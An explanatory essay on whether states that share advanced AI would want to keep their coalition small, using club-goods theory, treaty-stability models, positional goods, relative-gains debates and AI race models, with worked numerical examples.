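# Advanced AI as relative power, and why it can limit how many members a coalition wants

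## Why might a club with something valuable to offer want few members?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. One state might build it alone, or several might pool their money, chips and researchers and share the result. States that shared it would form a club, meaning a group that shares a benefit among its members and can keep it from outsiders. Such a club would normally be expected to grow, because the benefit attracts applicants and applicants bring resources. But part of what AGI offers a state may be power over other states, and that power shrinks as more states acquire AGI. Each new member would then reduce the power of existing members, who have a say in who joins. If they would lose more than they gain by admitting new members, they will turn away willing applicants and keep the club small.

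Economists have studied small clubs since the 1960s, mostly with other causes in mind.

### Public goods and clubs

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it. A loaf of bread, for example, is both rival and excludable. Economists call a good public if it is neither, like a stable climate. One country's enjoyment of a stable climate takes nothing from other countries, and no treaty can reserve the benefit for the countries that paid for it. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, describes club goods as non-rival, like public goods, but open only to people who pay a fee, and gives sports clubs, swimming pools and libraries as examples.

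The idea goes back to *An Economic Theory of Clubs* by the American economist James Buchanan (1965), which asks how many people should share a given good. Economic theory at the time usually treated goods as either purely private or purely public, and Buchanan wanted to cover everything in between. A pair of shoes is best used by one person, while a pure public good is best shared by infinitely many, because each newcomer can help with the cost without taking anything from the others. A swimming pool falls between the two, since each family that joins lowers the bill for the others but also takes up room in the water. An existing member wants the club to grow until the saving from one more family equals the loss of comfort. The educational series Essential Scholars (2023) adds that members have to choose the size of the pool and the size of the club together, since a larger pool suits a larger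 membership.

Buchanan's swimming pool club has a best size because too many members crowd the pool, but crowding seems a weak reason to keep states out of an AGI club. Members can copy a trained model cheaply, and they can build more chips if they run short. If the club refuses a state that would pay its share of the costs, it probably has another reason.

### The small-coalition paradox

Governments have more experience with the opposite problem, in which membership is open but few countries join. Environmental treaties are the standard case. No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if its membership is stable. This requires internal stability, meaning that no member wants to leave, and external stability, meaning that no outsider wants to join. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) formalize these conditions in *International Environmental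 Agreements*, using P(s) for a country's payoff as a member of coalition s and Q(s) for its payoff as an outsider when s forms. Internal stability requires that for every member, P(s) exceeds Q(s without that member). External stability requires that for every outsider, Q(s) exceeds P(s with that outsider added). Each member must also do at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated.

A worked example from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, shows how few countries can pass both tests. It is based on a model by the economist Scott Barrett, in which each country pays for its own pollution cuts and all countries benefit equally from everyone's cuts. If Q now stands for total cuts and q for a country's own, its net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where w is the value to it of one unit of cuts and c sets how steeply its costs rise. A country acting alone cuts until one more unit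 would cost it as much as that unit is worth to it, which happens at q = w/c. A coalition of n countries counts the benefit to all n, so each member cuts n times as much as it would alone.

With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, each country cuts 40 units and earns 3,800 if there is no treaty. If two sign, they earn 4,000 each, while the other eight earn 4,600 each without changing what they do. A third country earns 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and is assumed to join. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has three members, and would still have three if there were 50 or 200 countries. It raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 for a treaty of all ten. That larger treaty would give each country 20,000, but a country that quit would earn 32,600 if the other nine kept the treaty going.

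Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, coined the name "small coalition paradox" for this pattern, in which agreements on global public goods tend to be either small or shallow. A shallow agreement has many members, but they promise little beyond what they would have done anyway. In his model of ten identical countries, the countries form pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, explains that economists call this a paradox because the more countries a pollutant harms, the more they could gain by cooperating, but the less difference any one of them makes by staying out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that in a simple class of games, all 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. For some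 problems, even three countries are too many to sustain it.

The small numbers are only as reliable as the models' assumption that a country expects the other members to stay together after it leaves. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts this pessimistic school with an optimistic one, which holds that a coalition of all countries can be stable. Some models assume instead that one departure ends the whole treaty, in which case a country will stay as long as it is better off with the treaty than without any treaty.

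In Ray and Vohra's *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001), countries predict for themselves how the others will respond if they stay out of a treaty. Agreements are binding, and a coalition cannot change once it has formed. With four countries, one stays out because it foresees that the other three will cooperate anyway, giving it a payoff of 9.5 rather than the 8 it would get in a treaty of four. With five, a country that stayed out would expect the remaining four to split into one and three. It would get 10.5 alone and 12.5 in a treaty of five, so all five cooperate. Full cooperation fails with six or seven countries, holds with eight, and fails again until there are 13. The limit of three therefore depends on particular assumptions, but the incentive to stay out is more general, because an outsider benefits from the cleaner air without taking on the members' obligations.

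### Exclusion as the remedy

If outsiders can enjoy a club's benefits without joining, the obvious remedy seems to be to withhold those benefits from them. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on imports from all nonmembers. He calculates that a fairly low tariff is enough for high participation if the target price is at most $50 a ton.

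The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, works partly in this way, because its members ban trade in those chemicals with non-members. By Finus's count, it grew from 26 signatories in 1987 to 181 members some fifteen years later, although cheap substitutes for the chemicals and a fund for poorer countries probably helped too. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest a gentler variant, in which governments tie an environmental treaty to joint research and only signatories share in its results.

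An AGI club looks like an even easier case, because its members could withhold the benefit itself. Nordhaus's climate club has to rely on a tariff because it can't exclude outsiders from the benefit of lower emissions. He lists four conditions for a successful club: the members have something to share, each of them gains on balance, they can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost, and no member wants to leave. An AGI club could plausibly meet all four, but none of them concerns whether members want others to join. Members of a climate club do, because each new member cuts its emissions, which benefits the existing members.

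### Positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for goods that people value partly because others have less of them. Earning a university degree, for example, teaches people something and also moves them up the queue for good jobs. If everyone earns a degree, everyone still learns something, but no one moves up the queue. The positional value of a good is the part of its value that comes from having more of it than others have.

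AGI may well resemble the degree. A new medicine is worth as much to a state when its neighbours have it too, but an advantage in weapons, intelligence or bargaining is worth less once they share it. How much of AGI's value is positional in this way is a large question. To the extent that it is, existing members lose when an applicant joins, even if the applicant pays its full share of the costs.

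The environmental literature had already raised a similar idea, more or less in passing. In Carraro and Siniscalco's model, signatories share research, which lets their firms produce at lower cost than competitors in other countries. This advantage shrinks as more countries join and use the same technology, and each extra partner adds less to the research. A member's payoff can therefore rise as the coalition grows and later fall. Countries then divide into members, free riders that prefer to stay out, and countries that want to join but that the members refuse to admit. In the FAO's ten-country example, by contrast, all seven countries outside the coalition stay out by choice. Finus also warns that tying a pollution treaty to a club good may fail where the club's members have strategic reasons to keep their numbers down.

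A club may have only three members because other states don't want to join, or because its members won't admit them. Making the benefit more exclusive solves the first problem by giving other states a reason to join, but it doesn't make members more willing to admit them.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is how much better off it is than before, whatever happens to others. Its relative gain is how much its position improves compared with that of other states. Scholars of international relations have long argued over how much governments care about the second. One number, r, can express where a government stands:

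payoff = (1 − r) × absolute gain + r × relative gain

The value of r ranges from 0, where a state is indifferent to what others get, to 1, where it cares about nothing else. It may differ between states, and the same state may have a different r for each rival or in different decades.

The formula doesn't specify how to measure relative gain. Two convenient measures are the average gap, which is a state's gain minus the average gain of all other states, and the share of power, which is a state's power divided by the total power of all states. The two usually move together, but not always. Suppose three states each start with power 1, and one of them rises to 2. Its average gap is then 1 and its share is 50%. If all three states then double their power, to 4, 2 and 2, the leader's share is still 50%, but its average gap since the start has grown to 2.

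Now suppose the same three states each begin with power 1, and AGI doubles the power of any state in the club. Newcomers contribute nothing to the club, which isolates the effect of rank.

| Members | Member's power | Outsider's power | Member's share of power | Outsider's share of power | Member's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | – | 33% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
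| 3 | 2 | – | 33% | – | 0 |

A sole member holds half of all power. With one partner it holds 40%, and if all three states join, each holds 33%, the same share as at the start. Every state is then twice as powerful as before in absolute terms. That gain is very valuable if the power can cure diseases or run factories, but worthless if states can only use it against each other.

The two tests of stability give very different results here than they do for pollution. No member wants to leave, because a state that quits a club of three falls from 33% to 20%, and one that quits a club of two falls from 40% to 25%. Any state outside the club wants to join. If states could join freely, all three would become members. But if existing members must consent, then on these numbers the first state has no reason to admit a second, and two members have no reason to admit a third.

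The more AGI multiplies a member's power, the larger the share of power the founder loses by admitting a second member. If AGI multiplied a member's power by ten instead of two, a sole member would hold 83% of all power and each of two members would hold 48%, so the founder would lose 35 percentage points instead of ten. If every state joined, each would again hold 33%.

The average gap is in the same units as the absolute gain, so the formula can use it directly. At r = 0.5 the founder's payoff is 1 alone, 0.75 with one partner and 0.5 with two. At r = 0 it is 1 in every case, so the founder has no reason to exclude anyone. Real partners would bring money, talent or chips, which the founder has to weigh against its lost rank. At r = 0.5 a first partner is worth admitting only if the partnership raises each member's gain by more than a third. At r = 1 the gain would have to more than double,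 and the founder would never admit the third state, because a gain that all three share equally leaves the gap at zero, however large the gain is.

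## How much of the value of advanced AI is power over rivals?

In the three-state example, AGI did nothing except multiply power, so a newcomer could only lower the others' rank. Real AGI would also bring benefits that have little to do with rank. One way to separate these from the benefits that depend on rank is to ask whether a state would value each benefit less if a rival had it too.

### Which benefits lose value when a rival has them

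Medicine loses little or no value when other countries have it too, and a vaccine is worth more when neighbouring countries also use it, because fewer infections cross the border. Most scientific knowledge also keeps its value when shared, except for knowledge used in weapons or patents.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Every state therefore has a reason to share methods of keeping such systems under control. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because these links don't make a warhead more powerful, whereas making AI follow orders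 more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

Some of the economic benefits of advanced AI depend on being ahead of rivals, and others do not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the rewards of AI could reach $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. A country can share in that growth without leading it, because its people can buy cheaper goods and better services from abroad. But the report also lists influence over standards and access to new markets among the advantages of moving first, and these are worth less to a country whose rivals arrive at the same time. A firm also earns more from a product when no competitor can make it.

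An advantage in weapons, intelligence or bargaining, by contrast, is mostly positional.

| Benefit | If a rival has it too | Positional part |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and science | Worth about as much, sometimes more | Small |
| Accident prevention | Worth more, since accidents can cross borders | Small |
| Growth from cheaper goods and services | Worth about as much | Small |
| Profits, standards and market leadership | Worth less, though buyers gain | Medium |
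| Military, intelligence and bargaining advantage | Worth much less | Large |

One capability can fall into more than one row. An AI that finds software flaws lets a state repair its hospitals and power stations, and the repairs are worth just as much if other countries make them too. The same AI lets a state break into a rival's military networks, but only while the rival has not found those flaws. A state that could clear every intruder from its own systems while disabling an enemy's communications would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. If both sides had the capability, neither could be sure its own systems would work in a war, and both might hesitate to attack. The political scientist James Fearon makes these points in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

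### Decisive strategic advantage

People who think the positional part is very large are usually thinking of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the term familiar in 2014, defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". If AGI gave its first owner such an advantage, every other state's independence would depend on that owner's choices, and the gains in medicine would seem small by comparison.

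This view has influential supporters. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the United States and China are competing in AI mainly for a strategic advantage that rivals could not match. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would be decisive economically and militarily.

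*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the conditions under which superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to increase very quickly, because if it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. The new capability would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. The paper applies these conditions to superintelligence because the case that AGI would give such an advantage is weaker. A state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as countries did with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, and its rivals could do the same.

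### Does a lead in AI grow?

The first condition depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research. If it does, a lead might widen because better systems would help build still better ones. Researchers call the extreme version an intelligence explosion.

Faster progress gives the leader a larger advantage even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose one number can stand for capability, and a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months later. If capability doubles every year, the rival always has 71% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the rival has only 25%, so the leader has a far larger advantage to use during those six months. The delay may also grow if the leader can keep its best research tools to itself.

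Evidence from 2026 shows AI doing much more of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the American AI company published in June, cites a test of whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The paper also cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of its tests. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

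None of these figures shows that each generation of AI arrives faster than the last, and the figure for AI-written code comes from a company describing its own product. Writing code is also only one part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing the code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the remaining parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and AI cut that to nothing, the project would still take 60% as long as before, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. For a larger gain, AI would also have to take over the other work, such as reviewing code and choosing experiments.

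The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress might level off, though Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it sees no sign of it yet. AI might keep making researchers more productive while people set the direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might improve itself without people. Anthropic says it is on the second path. A lead could grow on that path, but human review and decisions would slow the leader down.

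Anthropic also argues that if one laboratory paused alone, this would simply change who leads. If so, the leading laboratory's competitors must be close behind. This evidence is about companies, several of them in the same country, so a state's lead over other states could be longer. But states can catch up too. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents may already show the early stages of an intelligence explosion, but also report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, citing sources that include an August 2026 interview with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

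### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon rejects the second condition. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence, and argues that none of it is likely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to protect it against a determined great power. Now its own weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Conflicts between nuclear powers depend heavily on which side will accept more risk, and that may be the weaker side if it cares more about the outcome. A huge AGI-driven economy would therefore do little to help one nuclear power conquer another.

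To change this, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both would be hard even with AGI. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender could also make the task harder with decoys. An attacker might try to disable the rival's command systems with a cyberattack, but the effect would probably be temporary, and the rival could disconnect those systems from outside networks.

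A perfect missile defence would have a similar problem, because bombs don't have to travel by missile. A rival could smuggle small bombs into the country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon. He doubts the value of trying to define something that people can't yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Their reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence could find every submarine. Fearon gives reasons to think it could not, though he concedes that a power such as mass mind control would defeat his argument.

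A more practical limit is that most states have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies better at taking territory from such states, and perhaps at taking marginal territory from nuclear powers. He compares this with Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country without nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally may therefore have much more to fear from a neighbour's AGI than China or the United States would from each other's.

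In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expects a rival's AI to neutralize its nuclear deterrent will want a lead in AI just as much as if the danger were real.

### How long would a lead have to be?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether the first state to reach AGI could use it to dominate the others. They count a system as AGI only if it matches the most competent people in every kind of cognitive work. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

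Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of an AI lead may matter more than crossing a particular threshold. An AI at level 30 might allow its owner to dominate a rival at level 15 without giving it much power over a rival at level 29. Supporters of a race seem to assume instead that whoever crosses the threshold dominates everyone who has not, including a rival just one step behind.

A lead of 15 levels would be hard to build and keep. Advances at the frontier may become more expensive, while followers can copy methods, train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the model itself. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-funded state attackers. Rivals that feared falling too far behind might resort to sabotage. An intelligence explosion, which offers the best chance of a long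 lead, would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these doubts into payoffs for two states that each decide whether to race. On the view they oppose, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

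With the revised numbers, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state can influence what its rival does, and that restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

They leave the loser's payoff at 0, but losing should also be less terrible if winning is less likely to bring domination. If that payoff rose above 1, a state would do better to hold back even when its rival raced. The loser's payoff matters at least as much here as the winner's.

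### Slow adoption

Having an AI model also doesn't immediately give a country the power it might bring. A good design for a swarm of drones has no military effect until factories produce the drones and soldiers learn to use them. Fearon expects delays at each of these stages, and thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a state could quickly turn AI into military dominance.

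The economic gains may be slow as well. Chatham House cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.5% over ten years. Chatham House calls this one of the most conservative estimates, and the figure is for AI well short of AGI.

Slow adoption gives rivals time to catch up, but it doesn't put countries on an equal footing. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* compares each country's use of the company's Claude chatbot with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would predict, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Use of one chatbot is a crude measure, but it suggests that countries with access to the same AI may benefit from it very unequally. If so, a state could gain on its rivals by using AI better, even if it didn't build it first.

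### RAND's model of the race

The RAND report models more formally when the advantage of being first would push states into a race. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that one of the two will develop AGI first.

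The first country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Other country: baseline | Other country: accelerated |
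|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the other country accelerates, both will pay c anyway, so a country can only improve its position by accelerating too. If the other keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. What matters is therefore whether

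(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If so, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If c is larger, restraint by both is stable, but so is acceleration by both, so each country will hold back only if it is confident that the other will too.

If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25, the better chance of being first that a country gets by accelerating alone is worth 1.5. When c is 1, two cautious countries get 7 each, but either could get 7.5 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 6. When c is 2, accelerating alone would yield only 6.5, so neither country has a reason to accelerate if the other is cautious. Restraint also becomes stable at c = 1 if the second country's payoff rises from 4 to 7, because the advantage of coming first is then smaller.

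Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. If cautious development brings higher returns in each round than acceleration, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. As AGI comes closer, those returns matter less relative to the prize for winning the race.

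The model takes A and B as inputs, so it doesn't show how large the advantage of coming first would be. A combines everything the first country expects to gain, from profits to military power. A large difference between A and B need not be positional, since a country might benefit from getting medicines sooner. The authors acknowledge that the second country might sometimes do better by learning from the first, and that a race with more than two countries could work differently.

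The weight on relative gains, r, shows what the positional part adds. Suppose A and B are now purely absolute gains, and each country also cares about the gap between them. Whichever country comes first is ahead by A − B, and whichever comes second is behind by the same amount, so the difference between winning and losing grows by a factor of 1 + r. The shared cost hurts both countries equally and leaves the gap unchanged, so it counts only with weight 1 − r. A country then accelerates against a cautious rival if

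(0.5 − x)(1 + r)(A − B) > (1 − r)c

With the same numbers and c = 2, restraint is stable at r = 0 but breaks down once r passes about 0.14. At r = 1, c drops out of the calculation, and a country would accept any danger that threatened its rival equally. Few governments can be that indifferent to their own survival, but even a moderate concern with rank makes a shared danger less of a deterrent.

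### The dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that the shared danger outweighs the prize. The United States could lose a race or provoke a war, they argue, and humanity could lose control of superintelligence, which could be far worse than either. In RAND's terms, they think c is very large. They say the possibility that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe is too serious to ignore, though they don't claim to know that it would.

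Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a full race has begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the American government has loosened some of its controls on advanced chip exports to China. This might mean neither government sees AI mainly as a route to domination. But Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If so, their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would value a lead once they took superintelligence seriously.

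### What would make the positional part large or small?

None of these works estimates how much of AGI's value is positional, but invented figures can show how that share affects a founder's decision to admit a partner. Suppose half of AGI's value to a state comes from medicine and science, which are not positional, a quarter from market leadership, which is half positional, and a quarter from military power, which is wholly positional. The state's overall r is then 0.375. In the three-state example, the founder would admit a first partner if the partnership raised each member's gain by at least 23%. If military power made up half the value and medicine and science a quarter, r would be 0.625, and the gain would have to rise by at least 45%.

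Military power would make up more of the value of advanced AI if AI improved in sudden leaps and if the leader could protect its models from theft and turn them into working weapons before others caught up. It would make up less if rivals stayed close behind or had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. This share may therefore differ between pairs of states, even when the AI is the same.

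Even a small chance of domination can matter. Suppose a state expects 10 units of benefit from AGI whoever leads, but sees a 10% chance that a rival's lead would do it 100 units of harm. The expected harm from a rival's lead is then as large as the benefit. If the chance is only 1%, the expected harm falls to a tenth of the benefit. Governments can't reliably tell which probability is closer to the truth.

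## When do states care who gains more?

So far we have taken r, the weight on relative gains, as given. For about a decade from the mid-1980s, international relations scholars debated what determines it, mostly in the context of trade and arms control. Their answers matter for an AGI club because an incumbent that doesn't mind an applicant's gains has little reason to refuse the applicant.

### Waltz and Keohane

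In political science, realists hold that each state has to look after its own safety because no authority stands above states, a condition they call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz, a leading American realist, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when two insecure states could both gain by cooperating, each has to ask "Who will gain more?" If one gains twice as much, it might use the difference to harm the other. A course from Britain's Open University quotes Waltz to explain why states may turn down even large absolute gains.

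Robert Keohane accepted much of this picture in *After Hegemony* (1984), including anarchy and self-interested states. But he thought states mainly seek absolute gains, and that realists were therefore too pessimistic about cooperation. He and others, later called neoliberal institutionalists, saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation.

Their standard example was the prisoner's dilemma, which also appeared in RAND's model of the race. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2025) uses a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. In a single meeting, each does better by cheating. Now suppose they may meet many times, and each will stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. A player who cheats then avoids a loss of 1 today but loses an extra 4 in every later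 meeting. Cheating leaves a player worse off overall if the chance of another meeting is always above one in five.

International institutions can help states cooperate by making cheating easier to detect and future dealings more likely. States may also hold back without an institution. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of a state that might leave a rival's spy satellites alone because the rival could shoot down that state's satellites in return.

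### Grieco's formula

In the game above, each player's payoff is simply what it gets for itself. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that this leaves out half of what worries realists. A partner might keep every promise and still be dangerous, because it gained more from the deal. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

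Suppose a deal gives a state 5 and its partner 8. The state's utility is then 5 − 3k. At k = 1 the deal is worth 2 to it, and at k = 2 it is worth −1. The state refuses once k exceeds 5/3, even though the deal would leave it 5 better off in absolute terms.

With only two states, this is the earlier formula on a different scale, with k = r/(1 − r). An r of 0.5 corresponds to a k of 1, and the state refuses the deal once r exceeds 0.625. An r of 1, where a state cares only about rank, would require an infinite k.

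Grieco expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally, and higher for security than for prosperity. He also expected it to rise if a state had been losing relative power, if the gains were easy to convert into capabilities, and if those capabilities were useful in other areas. He thought k was above zero even between allies, since a friend may later become an enemy. The Open University's *China and the USA* similarly reports that many realists think states worry about relative gains mostly when they face a powerful and hostile rival, and are freer to pursue joint gains with others.

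Judged by Grieco's list, AGI looks like a hard case for cooperation even among friends, because the same system could help run factories, analyse intelligence and design weapons. But the list shows only whether each circumstance raises or lowers k, not how large k is. If a state turns down the deal above, we can always explain it afterwards by saying that its k must have been more than 5/3. To predict the refusal, we would have to estimate k beforehand.

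### Defensive states and the timing of the offer

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care about their position mainly to avoid falling behind, not to get ahead. His formula doesn't quite fit that description. If a state gets 8 and its partner gets 5, its utility at k = 1 is 11, because the formula adds the state's lead of 3 just as it would subtract a deficit of 3. A purely defensive state would count only a gap against itself, so it would value that deal at 8.

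Even a purely defensive state might keep others out of an AGI club if it already has AGI when it decides. Suppose two states each have power 1, which AGI would double. If they agree in advance to build AGI together, each gains 1 and neither falls behind, so a defensive state would not object. But if one of them already has AGI, sharing it would add nothing to that state's power and 1 to the other's, so the owner would refuse at any k above zero. Sharing would leave both states with power 2, just as building AGI together would, but the owner would lose its lead. A club of defensive states may therefore be easier to form before any of them has AGI.

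Grieco's argument also depends on what states believe about each other. If all states were purely defensive and knew this about one another, none would have to fear a partner's larger gain. So the argument requires either that some states are more ambitious or that states can't tell which ones are.

Realists had long debated whether states usually band together against a rising power or join it, which they call bandwagoning. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* argues that revisionist states, meaning those that want to change the existing order, often join the stronger side because they hope to share in its gains. An AGI club might attract such states, and its members would have more reason to fear them than to fear applicants that only wanted protection.

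Good evidence about an applicant's intentions should therefore lower k. The effect may be small, though, because a later government could have different intentions and would still have the new capabilities.

### Powell's model

Grieco put a concern with rank directly into a state's preferences. The political scientist Robert Powell left it out and asked whether states would still behave as if they cared about rank. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991), each state tries only to maximise its own economic welfare. Miller explains the approach by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, but expect them to behave differently because their markets differ.

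In Powell's model, two states deal with each other over more than one round. They can cooperate by opening their economies, but each is tempted to protect its own while the other stays open. They can also go to war, and a state that gained more from earlier dealings is more likely to win.

If war would do great damage to both states, neither will start one, so a relative gain has no military use. The threat of economic retaliation in the next round may then be enough to keep both from cheating. If war would do little damage, a state that cheats can use its relative gain to attack. The victim may then be unable to retaliate, so a state that foresees this won't open its economy.

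The same logic applies to an unequal deal that both sides honour. Suppose two states each have an economy worth 10, and a deal would raise one to 15 and the other to 18. Either may later attack, and the winner takes both economies. Without the deal they are evenly matched, so an attacker could expect half of 20, minus the cost of the war. That is less than the 10 it already has, so neither has a reason to attack.

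Now suppose that after the deal, the state with 18 would win a war 70% of the time. By attacking, it can expect 70% of 33, or 23.1, minus the cost of the war. This is more than 18 if the war costs it less than 5.1, in which case it attacks. The other state can then expect only 9.9 minus its own costs, which is less than the 10 it would have had without the deal. So the other state accepts the deal only if war would cost the first state more than 5.1.

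Someone who applied Grieco's formula to this state would conclude that its k was above 5/3 when war would do little damage and below 5/3 when war would do a lot. But in both cases the state wants the largest economy it can expect to have.

On this view, r results from circumstances and can change with the military balance. Powell (1994) returned to this point in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, a review of the debate. As Miller summarises it, scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. They argued about whether states care about relative gains, when they should have been explaining why the concern is stronger in some settings, such as those where attack is easier than defence.

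### How much does a relative gain help in war?

The example assumed that the larger gain would change the odds of winning from even to 70%. Other odds give different results.

| Chance that the bigger gainer would win | It attacks if war costs it less than | Smaller gainer's payoff if attacked, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 | 13.2 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 11.7 | 3.3 |

At 60%, the smaller gainer would accept the deal however damaging war would be. Even if the other state attacked, the smaller gainer would get at least 11.4 on average, assuming war would damage both sides equally. A real government is unlikely to agree to a deal that it expects to end in war, so this result shouldn't be taken literally. But it does show that a relative gain has to greatly improve the odds of winning a war before it can outweigh a large absolute gain.

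Military technology therefore affects r by determining both how much a lead improves the chance of winning and how much damage the loser can do. If Fearon is right that AGI wouldn't free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, a war between the United States and China would do far more damage than any figure in the table represents, even if one of them had a large lead. By Powell's reasoning, neither would then have much to fear from the other's relative gains, at least as a cause of all-out war.

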